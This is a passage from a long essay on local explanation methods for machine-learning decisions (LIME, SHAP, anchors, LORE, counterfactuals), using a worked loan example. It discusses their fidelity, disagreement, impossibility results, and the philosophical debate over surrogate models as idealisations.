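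An anchor covers only inputs that leave the decision unchanged. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, a method that also produces counterfactuals. A genetic algorithm generates inputs close to the original input by repeatedly mutating and recombining candidates and keeping the best. It aims for half of them to get the same decision from the target model as the original input and half to get the other decision. LORE then fits a decision tree to these inputs. The branch that the original input follows becomes the rule for the decision. The branches that end in the other decision and require the fewest changes become counterfactual rules.

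In one example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule is that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000 are refused. One counterfactual rule grants the loan to someone over 25 who asks for 5,000 or less, and another to someone with a clerk's job and a car. These rules cover ranges of inputs, so the applicant learns more from them than from a single altered application. However, the method uses the tree to define both the rules and the fewest changes needed for a different decision, so it guarantees only that the rules hold in the tree. The target model may decide differently.

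The outputs of these methods therefore differ in what they imply about altered inputs:

| Output | What follows for an altered input |
|---|---|
| LIME's full linear model | a predicted output for any input near the original |
| LIME's coefficients alone | the direction and relative size of each feature's effect nearby, but no predicted decision |
| SHAP's scores | nothing directly, since they divide up the gap between this output and the average |
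| Anchor | the same decision, for a stated share of the inputs that meet the rule |
| LORE's rules | the same decision under one rule and the other decision under the rest, if the tree is right |

Kim and colleagues make a similar division. In their chart of explanation methods, surrogate models can be used to answer "what if" questions, but feature importance scores cannot.

### The surrogate's mistake about applicant B

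The surrogate "approve if income − debt ≥ 30" makes the same decision as the lender for everyone whose debt is 20 or less. This includes A and every altered version of A whose debt stays within that limit, so the surrogate correctly gives 45 as the income A would have needed for approval.

For B, the surrogate wrongly predicts approval at any income of 54 or more, because it leaves out the lender's second condition, on debt and years in the job. It correctly predicts that B would get the loan after cutting the debt to 15.

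Fitting a new surrogate close to B might not help. The lender refuses every applicant with an income between 40 and 50, a debt between 21 and 27 and less than five years in the job. A linear model fitted to those decisions would have coefficients of zero, so it would reveal no remedy. A wider neighbourhood would include some approvals, but then one straight line would have to approximate two separate conditions.

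Researchers measure this kind of error by fidelity, the surrogate's rate of agreement with the target model. Local fidelity measures agreement on altered inputs near one case. Suppose an auditor varies B's income from £35,000 to £55,000 in steps of £1,000 and changes nothing else. The surrogate agrees with the lender on 19 of the 21 inputs, so its fidelity is 90%. The two disagreements are at £54,000 and £55,000, the only incomes in the range at which the surrogate predicts approval, so every counterfactual about B's income that it produces in that range is false. If the auditor had tried only incomes from £40,000 to £50,000, fidelity would have been 100%.

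Global fidelity measures agreement across the whole population. The surrogate disagrees with the lender only on people whose income exceeds their debt by at least 30, whose debt is above 20 and who have been in their job for less than five years. If 3 in 100 past applicants fit that description, its global fidelity is 97%. B counts as a success because the surrogate and the lender both refuse B's actual application. Ribeiro and colleagues' statement that global fidelity would imply local fidelity is true only if the global agreement is perfect. Rudin treats such disagreements as a reason to reject surrogates for high-stakes decisions, and they are at least a reason not to accept an average as evidence for a particular explanation.

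Early evaluations mostly reported averages, and these did not always measure fidelity in this sense. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction used at most ten known features, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. That figure measures how well LIME finds the features a simple model uses, not how often LIME's linear model predicts the classifier's output.

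Another of their experiments was closer to a what-if test. They labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and used LIME's linear model to predict whether removing those features would change a classifier's output. Then they ran the classifier without the features to check the predictions. LIME predicted better than three other procedures on all four types of classifier, including a forest of 1,000 decision trees. This is good evidence that LIME's linear models contain some information about how a classifier would respond to a changed input, though it comes from sentiment classifiers that are now a decade old.

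### When explanations disagree

A lender could apply several of these methods to the same refusal. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often the results conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision, but they did not expect the numbers to match. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy had a positive contribution in one explanation and a negative contribution in another.

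Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and used them to compare LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. Their data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
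- For a network that assessed defendants on seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some of the defendants.
- For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

On the two tables of personal data, the methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about simple logistic regression. So disagreement tends to be worse for the models people most need help understanding.

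Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose, many relied on a method's reputation or picked the explanation that matched their intuition. The paper's summary reports that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements, but that figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

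Two explanations can conflict in this sense without either being false. LIME would give A's debt a coefficient of −1, because more debt lowers the lender's score. SHAP gave it +5 in the first comparison group, because A owes less than the average applicant. The signs are opposite because LIME's number describes the effect of changing A's debt, while SHAP's compares A with other people. A, or a data scientist, could mistakenly read both as advice about what to change.

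### Why importance scores are poor guides to change

Many people do read them that way. In one study of clinical trials, researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences are unreliable. Its theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP meets both conditions, but LIME does not.

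To see why, suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone, and both give a certain applicant 25 and past applicants an average of 30. Completeness requires the income score to be 25 − 30 = −5 for both. But near this applicant's income, the first lender's score may rise with income while the second lender's falls, as long as their scores for people with very different incomes keep both averages at 30. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the −5 whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their score.

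Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, they construct a model that behaves that way and receives that score. The proof requires that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can represent, and that the reference population includes someone outside the neighbourhood. If a user tries to tell from the score alone whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output, their worst-case chance of being right when it raises the output and their worst-case chance when it lowers it add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with a 0.5 chance of being right in each case.

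This result covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores predicted which direction of change raised the output, and whether the feature affected the output at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but no method was much better than chance on images. The gradient is reliable by definition for small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times on altered inputs.

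*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated group. The result matters most to a lender that retrains its model regularly and wants the same ranking each time.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) addresses the more basic question of when an explanation adds information to the decision itself. Given what the applicant already knows, the lender might be using any of a range of models. The refusal rules some of them out, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of decisions that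 was still possible after the refusal alone.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | a function whose gradient is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP scores | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
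| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth or any smooth function | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | a tree of any depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth or any smooth function |

The negative results hold because a complicated enough model can satisfy the explanation and still behave in any way on the sample. This remains true for any finite number of explanations, though for anchors the proof requires rules that do not overlap. A closest counterfactual is informative because every input nearer to the original must get the original decision. An anchor with 100% precision also fixes the decision for a whole region of inputs, which is why B's anchor about debt and years in the job is so useful.

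These results also apply to counterfactuals found by running the target model, which are usually not provably the closest. A's counterfactual at an income of 45 is true, but it doesn't show what the decision would be at 46 without more information. Suppose the lender also reveals that the altered application scored 3 points above the threshold, and that the score never changes by more than 1 point per £1,000. Then every application within £3,000 of the altered one would also succeed.

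Günther and colleagues say their results do not mean that explanations are wrong, or that they are useless for tasks such as finding bugs. Their definition of an informative explanation counts only what the explanation rules out with certainty, and they leave probable conclusions to future work. Someone who has good reason, from a source other than the explanation, to think that a lender's model changes smoothly may learn a lot from an explanation that this definition classes as uninformative.

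### Testing a surrogate's claims on the target model

A surrogate can help identify what to test even if nobody trusts its predictions. For B, the rule "income − debt ≥ 30" implies that raising income to 54 or cutting debt to 15 would change the decision. Running the lender's model once for each change shows that only cutting debt works.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues built this division of labour into FAX, a system in which a language model explains another model's decisions. The language model first drafts an explanation using several tools, including SHAP. It then splits the draft into separate claims and looks for those that rest only on SHAP, on similar indirect evidence or on its own general knowledge. For each of these, it plans up to three tests that could prove the claim wrong and runs the model being explained on altered inputs. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those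 that fail, and leaves out the undecided ones or marks them as uncertain. To test a claim such as "income was the most important factor", the system must first turn it into a prediction about an altered input.

Kim and colleagues tried this on Crafter, a simple survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained one player to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid fighting. If a draft explanation is that a player made a stone pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the player still makes the pickaxe.

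The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a question about a player's behaviour. To score an explanation, a second language model uses it to make five predictions about what the player would do in altered scenes. A program then runs the player in those scenes and counts how many predictions are right.

| Method | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| Language model with no explanation tools | 0.14 |
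| Language model with tools, without testing | 0.17 |
| The same, with a general instruction to reconsider the draft | 0.18 |
| Tool outputs shown directly, without a language model | 0.20 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

All the methods that used a language model produced fluent, relevant answers, so these differences did not show in the quality of the prose. The improvement came from testing, not from a second round of writing. When Kim and colleagues started from identical drafts, FAX beat the version that reconsidered them without testing in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

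Results were less clear on tables of data about diabetes, credit and reoffending. FAX scored 0.70 and a language model with no tools scored 0.74, where random guessing would score 0.5. The language model could apparently predict how the classifiers behaved from general knowledge, such as that high glucose suggests diabetes. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. FAX still scored about the same, at 0.71, while the language model fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). This suggests that some high scores for explanations reflect familiarity with the subject more than knowledge of the particular model.

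Even with testing, more than half of the predictions derived from FAX's explanations of the game were wrong. Kim and colleagues warn against reading FAX's score of 0.46 as the share of true statements, because the judge can make mistakes and the tests differ between explanations. An explanation that describes a few simple behaviours may get easier tests. With a smaller judge, FAX's score fell to 0.28, though it was still the highest.

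The study included no human readers, and all its language models came from one family. FAX used about 2.6 times as much text processing as the same system without testing. The study did not check whether the untested version would have improved with the same number of extra runs of the target model, if those runs weren't aimed at particular claims. The approach also requires permission to run the target model and inputs that a program can edit. An applicant who has only a refusal letter has neither, and would have to rely on the lender to do the testing.

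## Must an explanation built on a simplified model be false?

The surrogate "approve if income − debt ≥ 30" produced the false statement that applicant B would have got the loan with an income of £54,000. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues in four steps that every surrogate must be wrong for some inputs.

1. If a surrogate agreed perfectly with the target model, the lender could use the surrogate instead and would not need the original.
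2. So if the lender does need the original, the surrogate must be wrong about some inputs.
3. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
4. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, nobody can trust any of them, or the model they are supposed to explain.

The first two steps hold for a surrogate that has to cover every applicant, but not for one that covers only some. The surrogate above makes the same decision as the lender for everyone whose debt is 20 or less, yet the lender can't switch to it, because people with larger debts also apply. And a surrogate that is wrong about B can still be right about A. Rudin does not deny this, since she says a surrogate with 90% agreement explains the original most of the time.

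The third step may overrate surrogates, because agreement on real applications doesn't reliably show how many counterfactuals are true. Suppose 100 people apply and the lender refuses 40. Of those 40, 28 fail only the condition on income minus debt, 9 fail both conditions, as B does, and 3 fail only the condition on debt and years in the job. The surrogate reproduces 97 of the 100 decisions, so its fidelity is 97%. But if the lender used it to tell each refused applicant what income would have been enough, 9 would get a false answer and 3 would get no answer, because the surrogate approves them. So 30% of the refused applicants would get no true explanation.

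Whether the fourth step holds depends on who receives the explanation. An auditor who can run the target model can check whether a particular statement is false, but an applicant who has only a letter can't. The step's further claim, that nobody can trust the original model either, needs more support. A lender can judge its model by how many borrowers repay, regardless of the explanations. But that record would not show whether the model had treated A fairly, and checking fairness is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation.

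### The right predictions from the wrong features

Rudin thinks it matters more that a surrogate can match the target model's predictions almost perfectly while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the features. In Rudin's account, ProPublica then accused COMPAS of depending on race even when age and criminal history are taken into account.

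Rudin says this did not follow. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case, a surrogate could predict COMPAS's output fairly well and contain the rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though COMPAS has no such rule.

In an invented example, a program scores people by squaring their number of past convictions and uses no other information. An analyst who doesn't know the formula has the scores of four people from two groups, X and Y, and fits the best linear model that uses convictions and group.

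| Person | Group | Past convictions | Program's score | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 2 | X | 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | Y | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Y | 4 | 16 | 15.2 |

The linear model adds 3.6 points for each conviction and 2.4 points for belonging to group Y. Its predictions are all within 1.6 points of the real scores. But the 2.4 points come only from fitting a straight line to a curve, because group Y includes the person with the longest record. Persons 1 and 3 have the same record and the same score.

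This objection matters even to people who don't care about the model's internal steps. The linear model implies that group membership affects a person's score, but moving someone from X to Y would not change it. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which seems right here. If group Y gets higher scores on average, that may matter a good deal, but it doesn't show that the program uses group membership.

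Rudin's discussion of COMPAS leaves out a remedy for this error. The analyst's data contained only real people, whose group and criminal record were correlated. If the analyst could run the program on 0, 2 and 4 convictions for both groups, the best linear model would give group a coefficient of exactly zero. LIME works more like this, since it generates altered inputs. Outsiders can't do this with COMPAS because it is proprietary and they can't run it.

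### Reasons found afterwards

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to surrogates such as LIME and SHAP on legal and moral grounds. They say the explanations are not unique, not sincere and produced only after the fact. By "insincere" they mean that the method is designed to supply reasons that may not be the actual ones, not that software has intentions.

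Babic and Cohen compare an explanation algorithm to a parole clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, which this prisoner had not. So the clerk gives the missing diploma as the reason. That reason fits the data, but so might many others, and the judge may not have considered diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted equally well. Babic and Cohen say that an explanation algorithm can't distinguish the two patterns because it has no causal account of the model.

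This is a fair description of a surrogate that an analyst fits to past decisions, like the linear model for groups X and Y, but it is less fair to LIME. The clerk never asks the judge what she would have done with a different prisoner, whereas LIME runs the target model on thousands of altered cases. If T-shirts made no difference to the judge, changing the T-shirt would never change her decision, and LIME would give the T-shirt a coefficient close to zero.

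Their other main example shows a fault that LIME does have. An imaginary law school uses a small neural network to decide admissions from applicants' undergraduate grade averages and law-school entrance exam scores. The boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, but the school explains rejections with a straight line that lies close to the curve for typical applicants, who have an exam score of about 165 and a grade average of about 3.6. For an applicant who scored 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 would be enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. The explanation identifies the right feature but gives the wrong amount, so an applicant who relies on it and reapplies with a 3.0 will be rejected again.

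The school could fit a different line for each applicant, as LIME does. Two lines that touch a curve at different points don't contradict each other unless the school presents one of them as the rule for everybody. Babic and Cohen think using different lines makes matters worse, because two applicants who compare notes will find that no single rule accounts for both decisions. But they also suggest that the school could truthfully say that the formula is a rough approximation and that it did not actually use it. Once the school says this, their remaining complaint is that the explanation is of little use to anyone far from the point where the line fits.

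Babic and Cohen also answer a defence by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people mainly want to know whether a decision was justifiable. On her view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that is true of the applicant, such as a low income, even if something else caused the model's decision. Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two pilots, one flying behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but says that the gap between them had grown too wide, also a good reason, the follower won't slow down at the next cloud and they may collide. B is in the follower's position, because "Your income was too low for your debt" is a true and legitimate reason for the refusal, but B could act on it by earning £9,000 more and still be refused.

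Judges often can't say what really led them to a decision, so Babic and Cohen accept that the law has to make do with the reasons judges state. They see no need to accept this from algorithms, because people can build algorithms whose actual reasons can be inspected.

### Readable models instead

This is also Rudin's remedy. For high-stakes decisions, she wants organizations to use interpretable models from the start. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced a list of three rules for predicting re-arrest. The rules use only a person's age and number of past crimes. On data from Broward County in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check three rules by hand. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (If the errors are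 independent, the figure is about 73%.)

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features, once the data is properly prepared. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it.

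Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes similar results. In one study of 165,000 bail cases, a rule based only on the defendant's age and past failures to appear in court did as well as random forests trained on 64 features. The same method was competitive in 22 other areas. Páez presents this rule as a simple surrogate, but the researchers fitted it to past cases, not to another model's outputs, so it is better evidence for Rudin's remedy. When other researchers extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, the tree was less accurate than the forest.

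Babic and Cohen present both sides of the dispute over whether requiring a readable model reduces accuracy. Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable one can't be more accurate than the best model overall and may be less accurate. Rudin answers that when many models do about equally well on a task, at least one is often readable. Both points can be true, because the best readable model may be as accurate as the best model overall. In the imaginary law school, a linear model makes 9 mistakes on 150 students and the network makes 6.

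The loss is likely to be larger for images, language and forecasts from genetic data. These can have millions of inputs, and a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. Rudin thinks designers can make even image models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, but she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for such models.

These comparisons are from 2018 or earlier, and most use tables of data about people. They give a lender good reason to try a short rule list first, but they don't show how far such a list would fall behind the best models available now. Babic and Cohen propose that an organization should use a readable model by default, unless it has evidence that an opaque one would do better, but they stop short of a legal ban on opaque models. For criminal justice and for allocating donated organs, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for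 visible reasons. Rudin adds a commercial obstacle to readable models, since a company can charge for each COMPAS prediction but nobody would pay for a list of three rules.

### What the ideal gas law leaves out

When no readable model is good enough, people still need to know whether a simplified explanation can be true. Philosophers who defend post hoc methods call the critics' argument "the rationalization objection", and it has three premises.

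- P1: The surrogate works out its answers differently from the target model.
- P2: It sometimes gives different answers.
- P3: An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't give anyone much understanding of the target model's decision.

LIME satisfies the first two by design, so its defenders reject the third. They argue that some of the best explanations in science have both features.

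A favourite example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. The law follows from assuming that the molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. That assumption is false of every real gas, but the law still explains why a sealed container may burst when it gets hot. The assumption is an idealisation, a deliberate falsehood that helps people understand. The van der Waals equation corrects for the size and attraction of molecules. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in 25 litres, the ideal law gives a pressure only about 0.4% higher than the corrected equation does. For the same gas in half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal law's figure is about 25% higher.

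Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses an argument that LIME idealises in the same way. The argument finds three benefits of idealisation in both cases.

The most obvious benefit of a simplified model is that it is easier to use. The gas law is short enough to use by hand, and so is a linear model with a few features. Being short doesn't count for much on its own, since it is easy to write a short model that is completely wrong.

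Idealisations also indicate which factors make no difference. By setting the attraction between molecules to zero, physicists signal that it hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas. LIME similarly leaves out features or gives them a coefficient of zero. The lender's surrogate gives years in the job a coefficient of zero, which is correct for A, because A's debt is low enough that no number of years would change the decision at any income, but wrong for B, because the years matter once B's income reaches 54.

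The remaining benefit of simplifying a model is that it lets people focus on one pattern among many. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain this with a model in which pairs of bats trade favours repeatedly. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but leaving them out lets biologists see how returning favours benefits the bats. Similarly, LIME leaves out the effects of large changes to an applicant's data to show the effects of small ones, which the applicant is more likely to be able to make.

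The comparison refutes P3 as a general rule, because a model can work differently from its target, make some wrong predictions and still provide a good deal of understanding. But the comparison doesn't show that any particular surrogate resembles the gas law. Sullivan describes a simplification that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution, and to save computing time it treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped. Yet it had also made the model simpler and focused it on certain patterns, as a good idealisation would.

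Physicists can also show why their simplification works. Sullivan points to the virial equation, which adds a series of corrections to the gas law:

PV = nRT (1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …).

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. As the gas gets thinner, n/V shrinks and the corrections disappear, so physicists know when they can ignore the forces between molecules. A LIME explanation doesn't come with a derivation showing when its simplified model is accurate, but an auditor can run the target model on any altered input and get its exact output.

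### Which omissions do harm

The post on Cardiff University's blog makes the narrower claim mentioned earlier, that leaving out details does harm only when it affects which change of input, or "point of intervention", the explanation selects. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because he forgot the clutch pedal, without mentioning any physics or chemistry. The gas law would fail this test if someone applied it to a gas whose molecules attract each other strongly and wrongly concluded that cooling would have prevented an explosion. That failure wouldn't discredit the law's explanations of other cases.

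The criterion works well for the two applicants. Leaving out the second condition doesn't change A's remedies, so the surrogate's explanation of A's refusal is truthful by this criterion. For B, the same omission makes the statement about raising income untruthful, but the one about cutting debt is still truthful. The criterion therefore applies to individual statements and should not be used to approve or reject a surrogate as a whole.

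The criterion's "point of intervention" has to include the amount of change as well as the feature. The law-school applicant with an exam score of 175 learned correctly that better grades would help, but was given the wrong target. With this addition, the criterion rules out the same explanations that Rudin rejects. An explanation that selects race when the model doesn't use it selects an intervention that would have no effect.

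Páez also supports the use of surrogates, although he rejects the usual form of the gas-law comparison. He compares very simple surrogates to "toy models" in science and asks whether they belong to either of two standard kinds of idealisation.

- Galilean idealisations are temporary. Scientists simplify because the full calculation is too hard for now, and they plan to put the details back. Nobody plans this for a surrogate, which would turn back into the opaque model.
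- Aristotelian idealisations keep only the factors that really make a difference. Páez says that surrogates can't do this, because many equally accurate surrogates can use different features, and they can't all have found the true difference-makers.

He concludes that a surrogate's value is practical. A surrogate is good if it approximates the target model reasonably well and studies show that its intended users can work with it, for example by correctly predicting the effect of changing an input.

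Páez's second argument, that many surrogates can coexist because there is no known truth to check them against, seems too strong. A surrogate can be checked against the target model's outputs on altered inputs. A surrogate based on group membership and one based on squared convictions may fit four real people about equally well, but running the program on a fifth, invented person can show which fits better. Some rival surrogates will remain after any practical number of such tests, so Páez is right that a good fit alone doesn't identify the difference-makers.

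Páez is stricter in *Axe the X in XAI*, where he quotes Rudin to say that surrogates are always false and so can't meet his requirement that scientific explanations be true. He proposes replacing the label "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". His argument treats a surrogate as a claim about every input, but someone can also use one to make a claim about only some inputs. "Among applicants with debts of £20,000 or less, the lender approves exactly those whose income exceeds their debt by at least £30,000" is much simpler than the lender's full rule, and it has no exceptions. A simplified explanation can therefore be true if the explainer states a range in which it holds, though such a range is difficult to find for a large network.

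### Three rules for a surrogate

Sullivan accepts that a surrogate model is not objectionable just because it is false, and asks how to tell a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. In her framework, called SIDEs, a user works out what an explanation is for, what kind of idealisation it uses, what standards that kind must meet, how to turn those standards into testable rules, and how the result looks to the person who receives it.

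For the sake of argument, she assumes that explanation methods aim at "minimalist" idealisation, which may distort only what makes no difference. She then offers three rules for testing whether they succeed, where b is the target model and e is the surrogate.

| Rule | What it requires | Result for the surrogate "income − debt ≥ 30" |
|---|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x | Fails, for example at an income of 54, a debt of 24 and two years in the job |
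| Elimination | Removing any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves b's decision unchanged | Passes for A's and B's actual applications, since both stay refused whatever their years in the job |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with a probability above a chosen threshold | Passes for the map rule at a threshold of 0.95, if the surrogate matches 97% of decisions |

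To support a counterfactual, a surrogate has to pass the elimination rule on the altered input as well as the original. In B's case, the surrogate passes that rule on the real application and the probability rule overall, but its counterfactual about B's income is false because it concerns an income of 54, where B's years in the job do matter.

The elimination rule is better than the map rule at detecting when a surrogate uses the wrong features. Suppose a surrogate predicts re-arrest from race alone and matches the output of a program that actually uses age and criminal history. The surrogate might do well on the map rule, but it implies that age and criminal history are irrelevant, even though removing them would change the program's output. Sullivan suggests that a minimalist explanation may have to satisfy both rules.

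Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP risk failing all of them. In a 2019 study she cites, the best surrogate method agreed with the target model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. That fails the map rule, and she thinks even a probability of 0.8 may be too low to support a claim about causes. Her evidence on the elimination rule is indirect. Researchers have built classifiers that hide their most important feature from LIME and SHAP. Such a classifier can discriminate on real applications but not on the artificial ones these methods generate. She knew of no experiment that tests elimination itself, although the sufficiency measures mentioned earlier come close.

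Her analysis also covers counterfactual methods, including those that run the target model. The statements these methods produce can all be true, but someone has to choose a few from a great many, and the choice implies that the rest matter less. She also distinguishes claims about the model from advice about recourse. A method that ignores real connections between income, debt and employment can describe the model correctly and still give bad advice, which is a different fault from the one Rudin describes.

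Sullivan's main remedy is to use several methods together instead of expecting one to do everything. Chemists use two theories of molecular bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each is good at something the other is not. Auditors could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals in the same way. This would also make cheating harder, since attacks designed to fool LIME did not work against SHAP. But she notes that nobody has a rule for combining results that conflict, and that several explanations at once may confuse ordinary users, so the approach may suit auditors better than applicants. The methods also have to address the same question before agreement between them means much. LIME's −1 and SHAP's +5 for A's debt were both correct because the two methods addressed different questions.

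Sullivan also considers that explaining a single decision may be a new kind of idealisation with its own standards. Scientists usually simplify particular cases to reach a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe a particular case. She warns against using this as an excuse, because anyone who claims a new kind of idealisation has to show why it is legitimate.

### Knowing where the simplification stops

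The gas law misleads few physicists, because they know it fails at high pressure. Sullivan points out that the law's success depends partly on this knowledge, and that many people who receive explanations of automated decisions know little about how the models work. A chart of LIME's coefficients would not show B how far from the original application the linear model still holds.

Sullivan wants user studies to check whether people understand the purpose and limits of an explanation, but in a survey that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included any users. In the diabetes study, participants answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the decision tree than with a list of rules. This shows that they could read the tree, but not that they knew where it disagreed with the original forest. Physicists need that kind of knowledge to avoid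 being misled by a simplified model.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) holds these methods to a standard of "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the explainer acknowledges. The defence covers scientific research with models that researchers can access, and only methods that do better than random guessing. In medicine, for instance, a feature score may suggest that a certain biological mechanism matters, and researchers can then test this against other evidence. The explanation can be approximate because researchers can investigate further, which a loan applicant usually cannot do.

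Oh also argues from human experts, whom people trust even though they often make up their reasons afterwards. Some of the studies Oh cites found that experts' attention did not match the reasoning they reported. But this is a better argument for trusting experts' decisions than for trusting their explanations. A critic could accept that a lender's network is reliable, as a good doctor is, and still doubt every account of why it refused A.

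Oh's standard is still useful to the lender, because stating the limits takes only a sentence. The lender could tell A, "With your present debt, an income of £45,000 or more would have been enough. This would not hold if your debt rose above £20,000." It could tell B that no income would have been enough with the same debt and less than five years in the job. Both statements are entirely true, although they leave out most of the model. The lender can write them because it can read its own rule. For an opaque network, it would have to prove such a statement for a whole range of inputs or limit the statement to the inputs it had tested.

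### Testing a claim about race

Suppose a surrogate is used to explain a decision, and the explanation is that the person's race affected it. If race is one of the target model's inputs, this is easy to test by changing only the recorded race and running the target model again. If the decision stays the same, the explanation is false for that person, though race might still affect the decision for someone whose other inputs differ.

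When race isn't an input to a program, we can't change that input to see whether the score changes. "The program gave her a high score because she is black" is then false as a statement about which inputs made the difference, and Rudin is right that fitting a surrogate with a coefficient for race can't make it true. But people who ask whether a program is racially biased often want to know whether she would have got a lower score if she had been white, and the answer depends on what else in her life would have been different.

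Person 4 in the earlier example belongs to group Y, has four convictions and scores 16. Moving this person to group X does not change the score if the convictions stay the same. But if the police search members of group Y more often, and the same behaviour in group X would have led to only two convictions, the score would have been 4. The program computes both scores correctly, but deciding which one answers the question requires evidence about policing, which neither the program nor a surrogate fitted to its scores contains.

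## Does a true counterfactual name the cause of the decision?

A true counterfactual can lead people to a false conclusion about causes. The lender would have approved applicant A if A's income had been 45, and most people would infer that the lender refused A because A's income was only 40. Lawyers reason in much the same way when they apply the "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first.

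### Setting an input by hand

A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't start one, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Woodward therefore defines causes by what would happen under an intervention, a change that can affect the outcome only through the thing changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four requirements for an intervention that tests whether X causes Y.

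1. The intervention alone sets the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this rule if patients recover because they believe in the pill.
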